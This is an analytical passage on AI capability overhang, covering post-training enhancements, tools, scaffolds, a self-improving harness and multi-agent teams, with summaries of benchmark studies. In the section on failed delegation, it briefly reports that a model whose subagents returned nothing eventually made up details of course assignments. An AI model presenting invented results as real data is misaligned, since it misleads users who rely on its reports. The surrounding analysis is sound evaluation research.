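In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to turn such estimates into a trend. They were working on risk assessments for SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, and wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model would become as people found better ways to use it. This is close to asking how large a model's overhang is at release.

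They first adjusted each gain to an imaginary average task. For example, a browser seemed to give a gain of 20 on question answering but less on other tasks, so they counted it as 8. Then they reduced the gain from each further enhancement of the same type by raising it to a power below 1. The store of text had an adjusted gain of 2, but it does much the same job as a browser, so their combined gain was 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9.

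By late 2023 their totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution selection, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and only 16 for tools. To combine the five types, they counted the largest in full and gave each of the others less weight than the one before:

Total = 169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,000

Simple multiplication would give more than 860 million. The weights are powers of a constant, 0.6, which the forecasters chose largely by judgement. If the constant were 0.3, the total would be about 1,200, and if it were 0.8, about 2.4 million. The fitted growth in their estimates was about tenfold a year, ranging from fourfold to fortyfold across the values of the constant they thought defensible.

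Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. Some of the growth came from using more and more computation to run each enhancement. After checking with the developers of LATS, for instance, they found that running it took about 168 times as much computation as producing a single answer, twice the earlier estimate. They also expected the gains to have a limit. They pointed out that no prompt or scaffold could plausibly make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so the possible gain for GPT-2 on that task must be less than 10,000-fold. Their total for all the enhancements is 45,000-fold, which suggests that the formula overstates how much they could together improve one model.

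They concluded that researchers should take a fixed model, test different combinations of enhancements on it and track its raw scores. Nobody has much reason to do this thoroughly. As Aaron Scher points out, developers replace a flagship model within a few months and its underlying pre-trained model in a little under a year, so moving to the new model makes more sense than continuing to improve the old one. A model could therefore have a large overhang that nobody discovers.

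### Tool use moves into training

The measure requires a model without the enhancement for comparison, and such models have become harder to find. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models in both tool use and step-by-step reasoning, rewarding attempts that pass an automatic check. *AutoScaffold* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with such rewards as a standard way to prepare models for reasoning and agent work.

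Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, gives the best-known estimate of the gain from reasoning. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models and used it to estimate how much pre-training compute would have matched the company's first reasoning model, o1. On a test of PhD-level science questions, this was about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, which o1 was probably built on. Results for other tests and for Anthropic's Claude models varied widely but centred on about ten times. Pre-training compute had usually grown about a hundredfold from one numbered GPT model to the next, so a tenfold gain is like half a generation (10 × 10 = 100).

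With the Claude models, Epoch AI could separate the effect of training from that of extra thinking at run time, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking. The two contributed about equally, a factor of roughly three each. Extended thinking made the model expensive to run, because its output was 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch AI also had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement, including one that tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken.

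For a while, this kind of training improved models at little cost. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for everything afterwards. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could match the results of $200 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. But developers were increasing the compute for the later stage by up to ten times every four months. At that pace, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training catches up with it in eight months. The low one-time costs in the 2023 survey are therefore a poor guide to the cost of teaching a current model to be a good agent.

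Newer estimates are scarce. Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lists only three figures for improvements after pre-training: the 5-to-30-fold range from the 2023 survey, the tenfold gain from reasoning, and Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year, published without explanation. None of them isolates the value of tools in a recent model. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use after pre-training, so outsiders can't calculate a reliable trend.

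Some evidence suggests that a tool's value now depends on how the model was trained. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) compared models that could only write a program and receive error messages with the same models working directly in a coding environment. Direct access made almost no difference to the preview versions of DeepSeek V4. It clearly helped the final versions, which were built on comparable pre-trained models but had much more training as coding agents. Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that this training replaces much of what a scaffold used to do, such as deciding what to try next and recovering from errors, but the versions may have differed in other ways.

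Training doesn't always give a model what a scaffold adds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports that when small models were trained on a box-pushing puzzle and on nested brackets, more data and longer training did not reproduce the scaffold's benefit. On a kind of arithmetic, however, a model trained to reason at greater length eventually did better than one with shorter reasoning and a scaffold to search for answers. These are toy problems, but the results suggest that some scaffolds will stay useful however developers train their models.

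Enhancements are also becoming part of how models are trained, which makes the two harder to separate. In *AutoScaffold*, one language model writes hints and partial solutions for another that is still in training. Models may also come to be trained to delegate to copies of themselves. In an August 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain (a co-author of the 2023 survey) predicted that developers would train agents to work together instead of relying on elaborate prompts.

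If a developer trains a model to use a browser and a code interpreter before releasing it, most of the benefit arrives with the model, which weakens the case for a large overhang in familiar tools. An unfamiliar tool, such as a proof checker for a field that had none, could still raise the model's abilities within days if the model has had enough general practice with tools to learn the new one from its instructions.

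Compute-equivalent gain is badly suited to detecting such a jump, because the same model without tools may not be able to attempt the task. METR (2026) has proposed instead measuring an "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which AI agents and human workers make equal progress on a problem. This measure includes the cost of running the agent, and it can show the effect of a new tool even on tasks that no model could attempt without tools.

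## The same model with different tools and scaffolds, 2025–2026

Researchers can keep one model, change the software around it and compare the raw scores, without converting them into training compute. Several groups did this in 2026. Their experiments measure two effects that people often confuse: how much a model gains from having tools at all, and how much a model that already has tools gains from a different scaffold. A large effect in one comparison is little evidence of the effect's size in the other.

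### With and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors created it because models were scoring above 90% on older tests. A model can attempt the questions by reasoning alone, so researchers can compare the same model's scores with and without tools, which most agent tasks don't allow.

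Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview correctly answered 56.8% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.7% with web search, a page fetcher and code execution, according to an online digest of the company's results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The later Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, according to a forum post about its *System Card*. Tools therefore added 7.9 points for the older model and 5.5 for the newer one. Mythos 5 may have gained less because it had already learned some of what the older model had to look up. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

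The comparison is imperfect because a model that can search the web might find the answers. To limit this, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the test, had another model check the transcripts, and counted confirmed copying as wrong. In the version with tools, the software also compressed the model's working notes every 50,000 tokens and let it continue for up to 3 million. Some of the gain may come from being able to work longer.

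A new model version can raise a score as much as tools do. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at 74.2% on the same test with tools and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at 65.6%. The 8.6-point gain is slightly more than either Mythos model gained from tools. The same page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% with tools, about what Mythos Preview scored without any, although a company's tests of a competitor's model deserve some caution.

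Academic questions depend mostly on knowledge and reasoning, so tools raise scores less on them than on GAIA, where many answers are on a web page or in an attached file. When a model can't attempt a task without tools, its whole score on that task comes from having them.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

The largest effect in the recent scaffold studies comes from an independent researcher. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA's public questions, using 53 from the easiest level and 86 from the middle one. Each model had three attempts at each question. The scaffolds were:

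- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- Planner, actor and rater, in which the same model plays three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
- Planner, then executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

On the middle level, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. The table gives the scores on that level, excluding runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's API.

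| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor | Largest gap (points) | Gap between the two planning scaffolds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 10.9 |
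| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 4.3 |

The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out runs that hit the fault, which affected only Claude models and only in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, which is probably too low because the fault had nothing to do with the model's ability. But leaving them out may overstate how well the planning scaffolds perform, because the fault tended to occur after the software had trimmed a long prompt, and long runs may be harder. The real gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

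The scaffolds also had different tools: ReAct had a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The largest gap therefore reflects both the tools and the loop. Opus scored almost the same in the two scaffolds with identical tools, which the last column compares. Most of its 28 points could come from the search tool or from making a plan first, and the experiment can't separate the two.

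The three-role scaffold is a small form of self-delegation. It beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models, but its leads of 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Compared with the simpler planner-and-executor scaffold, which is the fairer comparison, it raised Haiku's score by 26 points, lowered Gemini's by 11 and made no clear difference to the other three. Haiku did badly with the planner and executor, which did not revise the plan. It scored 23% on the easiest questions, down from 46% with ReAct. The three-role scaffold's rater, which sends bad answers back, may have rescued some of those runs, but Starace did not test that explanation.

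More tool calls did not bring better results. On the middle level, ReAct agents made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, against 9 with the three roles and 6 with the planner and executor. When a tool call failed partway through, ReAct agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for the three roles and 51% for the planner and executor. Gemini with the planner and executor had the best score on that level and was also the cheapest combination, at 23 cents per correct answer.

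All these tests were run with the models' extended thinking turned off to save money. A model that thinks at length before acting may make its own plan, so a scaffold that asks for one would add less. The gaps may therefore be smaller with thinking turned on.

### Coding scores barely move, but costs do

Scaffolds have made less difference in recent coding tests, at least for strong models. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 tasks built from real software upgrades. The agent receives one release of a program and a description of what the next release should do, and must write the new features. The median upgrade changed about 3,700 lines across 51 files. Thirteen models attempted the tasks in the OpenHands scaffold, where the model takes one action per turn with clearly labelled tools. Eleven also attempted them in Terminus 2, where the model sends several commands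 at once.

| Model | Tasks completed in OpenHands | Tasks completed in Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21 | 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21 | 24 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14 | 19 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 13 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 12 | 5 |

The two Claude models each completed one fewer task when they moved to Terminus 2, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed nine fewer. Xu and colleagues conclude that top models are robust to the choice of scaffold. The evidence is fairly thin, because the only top models they tested in both scaffolds came from one company and each model had a single attempt at each task. Kimi-K2.6, a much weaker model on this test, also changed by only one task. But even the best model completed fewer than half of the tasks, so Claude's differences were not small because its scores were near the maximum.

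Room to improve is a bigger problem for the other large coding comparison. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) corrected a well-known set of software engineering tasks and ran three open-weight models (models anyone can download) on all 642 tasks that remained. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gave the model only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, added tools for reading, searching and editing files and had no such limit.

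GLM-5.3 completed 95.6% to 96.6% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold, and Kimi K3 completed 96.0% to 97.7%. Scores this high leave little room for a scaffold to improve them. On the 51 hardest tasks, where there was more room, GLM-5.3 still completed 43 or 44 with every scaffold, and Kimi K3 completed 41 to 45. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, completed 84.1% to 91.6% of the full set and 21 to 32 of the hardest tasks. Across all runs, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7%, and the task 32%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run.

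The amount of computation varied more across scaffolds than the scores did. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per completed task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that found much larger differences in cost. Agents were given one routine job on the code-hosting site GitHub, which was to find a reported problem, apply a supplied fix and submit it for review. A model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single workstation, finished the job in all seven scaffolds. The most expensive run cost 139 times as much as the cheapest. Two deliberately minimal scaffolds were 5 to 28 times cheaper than the other five. These ratios come from one easy job, so they may not hold for longer work.

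If a new scaffold halves the computation per task, a company can run about twice as many copies on the same computers. A scaffold can therefore increase the total work that AI does even if it leaves a benchmark score unchanged.

### Which parts of a scaffold help

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improve its own scaffold, then tested the improvements one at a time. They started with a scaffold that offered only a command line and ran it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work in a computer's terminal. Each round had four steps:

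1. GPT-5.4 attempts every task at least twice in the current scaffold.
2. The software compares the results with the previous round's predictions and undoes edits that did not work.
3. A second agent, also running GPT-5.4, reads the records and writes a report on why tasks succeeded or failed.
4. A third agent uses the reports to edit the scaffold, and predicts which tasks each edit will fix and which it might break.

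The agent could not change the model, the checker or the amount of thinking allowed, so it could not raise the score by altering the test. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. Lin and colleagues then went back to the original scaffold and added one component at a time.

| Added to the original scaffold | All 89 tasks | The 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.7% | 51.7% |
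| Memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| System prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The memory held 12 lessons from earlier runs. The main new tool was a better command line that showed the model hints from nearby files. The middleware, which is code that runs between the model and its tools, forced one last check before the agent could finish. The system prompt was 79 lines of general advice, and adding it alone made performance slightly worse.

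Memory, tools and middleware gained a total of 11.1 points when added separately, but all four components together gained only 7.3. Several of them made the agent check its work, so combining them wasted time on repeated checks. On the hard tasks, memory alone did better than the complete scaffold. This is direct evidence for the diminishing returns that Davidson and colleagues suspected from combining enhancements.

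The 7.3 points are probably an overestimate of the general benefit. Lin and colleagues developed the scaffold on the same 89 tasks used to score it, and they reported the best of ten rounds. When they moved it unchanged to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the success rate went from 75.2% to 75.6%, with 12% fewer tokens used. The scaffold also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5 to 10 points, but they were tested on the original 89 tasks, where lessons learned from those tasks would help.

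The experiment supports the premise that scaffolds can improve much faster than models, since an AI improved the scaffold in less than a day and a half. It is weaker evidence that this could continue for long. About a third of the tasks the editing agent expected to fix did start working, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. But the agent foresaw only 11% of the tasks its changes would break, so the score sometimes fell from one round to the next.

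### Newer models in an unchanged scaffold

*RoadmapBench* allows a comparison between changing the model and changing the scaffold. Moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 added eight completed tasks in either scaffold, while switching scaffolds changed the total by one. However, Xu and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 at a higher thinking setting, which may explain part of its lead. Moving from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 added four tasks in OpenHands and nine in Terminus 2, so testing only in OpenHands would have shown less than half of the gain measured in Terminus 2.

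In Lin and colleagues' experiment, too, a gap between models remained despite a good scaffold. With the improved scaffold, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 62.5% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 61.8%, both below the 69.7% that GPT-5.4 scored with only a command line.

GAIA is a counterexample. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71% to 74% in the planning scaffolds, while the more capable Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct. A bad match between model and scaffold can therefore lower a score by more than the difference between two models. For this reason, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that performance is a property of the model and scaffold together.

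For someone who already uses a reasonable scaffold, though, switching to another usually improves results less than moving to the next model does. Developers replace their best models every few months, so switching scaffolds saves perhaps a few months of waiting. This gain is useful but too small to make an ordinary human-level model superhuman.

### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

If scaffold gains shrink as models improve, little of this kind of overhang may be left by the time AI reaches human level. Several coding results suggest that the gains do shrink. The best models in *RoadmapBench* and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* scored about the same in every scaffold, while some weaker ones gained or lost a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to elicit its abilities and 62.2% with more, according to a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues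 that Starace cites.

Very simple scaffolds also do well with current models. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding scaffolds and found that mini-swe-agent has only about 100 lines of code. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger, though the scores come from different models and dates. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the bare command line (69.7%) beat two of the three ready-made scaffolds, OpenCode (47.2%) and Terminus-2 (62.9%), but not the third, OpenAI's Codex (71.9%).

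Some parts of a scaffold can become harmful. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic advises developers to remove the work-checking instructions they wrote for earlier models, because these make Claude Opus 5 check too much. Anthropic also reports that the model delegates to other instances better without being told to. Both changes fit the wider trend, which Guo and colleagues also describe, of training models to do what scaffolds used to do.

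Starace's study is the main evidence on the other side. Starace predicted before collecting data that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. This held on the easiest questions once the faulty runs were removed, with a gap between the best and worst scaffold of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the most capable Claude model gained the most from a better scaffold. A statistical test confirmed that the scaffold's effect differed between models, but not in the predicted direction.

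Starace offers two explanations. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or Opus may have scored too close to the maximum on the easy questions for a scaffold to make much difference. A third possible explanation is that the scaffolds had unequal tools. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the gaps on the harder questions were 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, the pattern Starace had predicted. Opus needed little help organising its work, but ReAct's tools may have lowered its score. This explanation doesn't fit every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in the study, yet its results with the same two scaffolds still differed by 11 points.

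Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models gained more from the improved scaffold because stronger ones can work out the same methods for themselves. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weakest model they tested, gained 5.1 points, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, which started 15 points higher, gained 10.1. A model may need a certain level of ability before it can make use of better tools.

On balance, stronger models seem to depend less on a scaffold to plan, give reminders and check their work. There is much weaker evidence that they depend less on the tools themselves. A more capable model still can't read a file that it can't open. If this distinction is right, the scaffold gains most likely to last until human-level AI come from tools that give a model new information or new ways to act.

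The dispute also affects how people interpret past progress. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, and according to Starace, METR treats its published figures as lower bounds because better scaffolds could raise them. It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others. If older models had more unused ability than newer ones, part of the measured improvement came from training models to do what older models could already have done with better scaffolds, and underlying ability grew more slowly than the figures suggest. If newer models have just as much unused ability, the figures are all too low, but the rate of progress they show may be about right.

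## Teams of copies compared with a single model

Once a model has good tools and a good scaffold, its developer can still get more out of it by running more copies. The copies can attempt the same problem separately, split a long task or check one another's work.

### What extra copies can add

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Copies can make those attempts at the same time, so 100 copies of the model could produce a solution about as quickly as a single model that nearly always succeeds.

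Generating 100 answers to a problem, each with a 2% chance of being right, helps only if someone can recognise a right answer. Picking one at random still gives a 2% chance of being right, and choosing the most common answer fails if a wrong answer is more common than the right one. A proof checker or a good set of tests can identify right answers, but even a slightly unreliable checker loses much of the benefit. If it accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept about two right answers and five wrong ones on average, so a random choice among them will usually be wrong.

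The 87% also depends on the attempts being independent. A model that solves 2% of a set of problems might have a 2% chance on each problem, or it might always solve the same few and never the others. In the second case, 100 attempts solve no more problems than one attempt does.

Dividing a task among copies saves time, but Amdahl's law limits the gain, as it does for automated research. If a share *s* of the work must happen in sequence and *n* copies split the rest evenly, the task goes faster by a factor of 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*). When a tenth of the work is sequential, 10 copies make the task 5.3 times faster and 100 copies make it 9.2 times faster, but no number of copies can make it more than ten times faster. The formula leaves out the time copies need to divide the work, explain it to one another and combine the results.

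Checking can do harm as well as good. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple model of copies that discuss their answers in rounds. In each round, a copy with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and a copy with the right answer abandons it with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the copies are right, one round changes that share by

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

Discussion therefore helps only while *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, the threshold is two thirds. A team that starts with 50% of its copies right rises to 55%, while a team that starts at 80% falls to 76%. The same switching rates can thus help a weak team and hurt a strong one, although this calculation assumes, probably unrealistically, that a copy is equally likely to switch however many others disagree with it.

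### Giving a team and a single agent the same compute

Five copies may beat one agent because they use five times as much computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by giving teams and single agents the same prompts, tools and total allowance of reasoning, so each member of a team had a smaller share. The researchers, mostly at Google, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of agent tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: independent copies whose answers were combined without being compared, copies under a coordinator, copies that debated as equals, and a mixture of coordination and debate. They tested 260 combinations in all.

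The table gives average success rates for the single agents and two of the team designs.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent copies | Copies with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Common office work | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
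| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Coordinated teams did much better than single agents at financial analysis, where the work divides naturally. One copy could read the news about a merger while another read the company's official filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. In Minecraft, the same design halved the success rate. A single agent that needed a wall of a certain stone looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one copy to research the recipe and another to check supplies that all the copies could already see, so only the third did necessary work. The messages between them also used up reasoning that the task required.

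Copies that debated did a little better than a single agent at office work (66.4%) and web search (34.7%). Across all tests and team designs, working in a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%, but individual results ranged from an 81% gain to a 70% loss, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This matters for takeoff because it suggests that copies help most with work that is still too hard for one agent, and least with work that a human-level model already does well. The evidence for the threshold is fairly weak. It comes from a statistical interaction between the single agent's score and team size, which was no longer clear once the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks. Two of those sets had just 20 tasks for each combination.

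Many other studies compare a team with one quick answer from a single model, which makes teams look better than they are. *PACE* includes a formula for a fairer comparison. If *K* copies debate for *T* rounds, and each copy reads the others' latest answers after the first round, the debate uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of an attempt's tokens that are in the answer and not in the prompt. For five copies and two rounds, this is 10 + 20*r*. If prompts and answers are equally long, the debate costs as much as 20 separate attempts, so those 20 attempts are what it ought to beat.

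Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single quick answer, but in 53 of them the lead disappeared when the single model could make several attempts. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with several attempts or a matched budget. One of the nine studies had tested five copies on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate between the copies raised this to 71.5%. But a vote on the answers they gave before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, about three points more than the debate, and used less computation.

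Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found much the same on questions that require linking several facts. With equal thinking budgets, a single agent matched or beat teams in three model families. They argue that a message can pass on only part of the information its sender has, whereas a single agent has all of it. This assumes that the agent uses the information well, and they expected teams to become competitive when it doesn't.

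Agents often do worse when they have more to read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested models on the same 15 kinds of office task with increasing amounts of information, such as longer course pages and fuller inboxes. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks with about 8,000 tokens of information and 14.7% with 256,000. Splitting the material among copies could help a lot in such cases, even if it made no sense for a short problem.

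### Teams that search in parallel

Teams have their best results on search tasks. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, assigns parts of it to subagents and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test of research questions. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

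Teams used more compute than single agents in this comparison. A single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team used about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. However, a single agent may have no good way to use four times as many tokens if its prompt is already full. For that reason alone, a team can be worth its cost if the task is valuable enough.

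Running three to five subagents at once, each able to use several tools at once, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. That is up to a tenfold speedup, though some of it came from the tools. The lead agent had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole system. Anthropic thought most programming was a poor fit for teams because it has fewer parts that copies can do separately, and because agents were not yet good at coordinating with one another while working.

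Much of the coordination in Anthropic's system came from prompts. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave only a brief request for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis and two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic then told the lead agent how many subagents to use for each kind of question and to give every subagent a clear goal and boundaries.

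Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to manage a team of subagents itself. According to the announcement on its Kimi website, the model can direct up to 100 subagents, which together make up to 1,500 tool calls. Moonshot trained only the coordinating agent and kept the subagents fixed. Without extra rewards, the coordinator tended to do everything alone, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse", so the company rewarded it for starting subagents. Because this could have taught it to start subagents needlessly, Moonshot also rewarded it for subtasks that the subagents finished. Moonshot gradually reduced both rewards to zero during training, until only the quality of the final result counted.

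Moonshot also measured time by counting the coordinator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. If the coordinator takes 2 steps and three subagents take 5, 8 and 20, the stage counts as 22 steps. Starting more subagents saves time only if it shortens the longest chain of steps. By this measure, a single agent needed 3 to 4.5 times as many steps as the swarm to reach the same results on broad searches. A speedup of 4.5 with all 100 subagents running would mean that about a fifth of the work was sequential, but many runs probably used fewer subagents.

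The swarm also got better answers. On BrowseComp, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as an ordinary single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. But a single agent that cleared old material from its prompt when it ran short of room scored 74.9%, so most of the improvement did not require copies. On a test that involves filling in large tables from the web, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%. Moonshot did not publish a comparison at equal compute for either test.

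### When delegation goes wrong

Training a model to delegate matters because an untrained model can do it badly. On the *LOCA-bench* tasks with 128,000 tokens of information, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% in a simple loop and 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent scaffold, which encourages the use of subagents. In one type of task, the model had to collect details of quizzes and assignments from a university's course website. It started many subagents but did not give them the tools to read the site. After they returned nothing, it had to do the work itself with much less room left in its prompt, and it eventually made up some of the details. GPT-4 failed in a similar way in 2023, when it left login details out of its messages to its copies.

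The drop is five or six tasks out of 75, which could be chance, and the Claude Agent scaffold also differed from the simple loop in other ways. Still, the failed runs show that the subagents could not have helped, however capable they were. Changing the tools helped the same model far more. It completed 49.3% of the tasks when Zeng and colleagues used Anthropic's version of a feature that let it write short programs to call its tools and return only the useful results.

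*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation by giving a coordinating model no tools and hiding part of the task from it, so that it had to rely on subagents drawn from a pool of smaller models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model tested both alone and as a coordinator, averaged 23.8 alone and 33.1 as a coordinator. Its score improved most, from 16.1 to 40.4, on questions about collections of more than 24 documents, which fits the idea that teams help when there is too much for one agent to read. It did slightly worse at diagnosing faults in computer systems and at downloading batches of files. Because the subagents could be other models and used extra computation, these results don't show how much copies alone would help.

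The models were generally worse at combining the subagents' results than at dividing up the task or assigning the parts. Running more subagents at once did not reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most in parallel, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number because it organised the work with less waiting and repetition.

### Why copies share errors

Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same gaps in their knowledge. Developers usually add some randomness to each answer, so the copies may reason differently. Voting among copies therefore corrects careless slips, but it does little about a mistaken belief that every copy holds.

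The 14 comparisons of voting and debate give a rough idea of how much this matters. If five copies each had a 67% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 80% of the time. The actual vote was right 74.7% of the time. Copies that tended to fail on the same questions would produce such a shortfall, though some of it could come from averaging across models and tests of different difficulty.

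Discussion cannot make up for missing information when every copy has read the same prompt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if the copies' separate evidence contains no information about the answer beyond what they all share, no exchange of messages can add any. More discussion may still help the copies work out what the shared evidence implies, but so would more thinking by one agent. Discussion can add information when the copies have different evidence. For example, if three copies each see one coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd, no two of them can do better than guessing, but all three together can always get it right.

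Giving copies different information does not guarantee that they will pool it. *PACE* includes an experiment with a hidden profile, a problem from psychology in which the clues that everyone has favour a wrong option and only the private clues reveal the right one. Copies of an open-weight model that debated with different clues did worse than random guessing among the four options, and worse than copies that received unrelated messages. Stronger models might do better.

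Kim and colleagues tested web search with 13 teams that mixed different models, whose mistakes should overlap less than those of copies. Compared with teams of only the stronger model, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. The test was small, but it provides no evidence that variety makes up for weaker ability.

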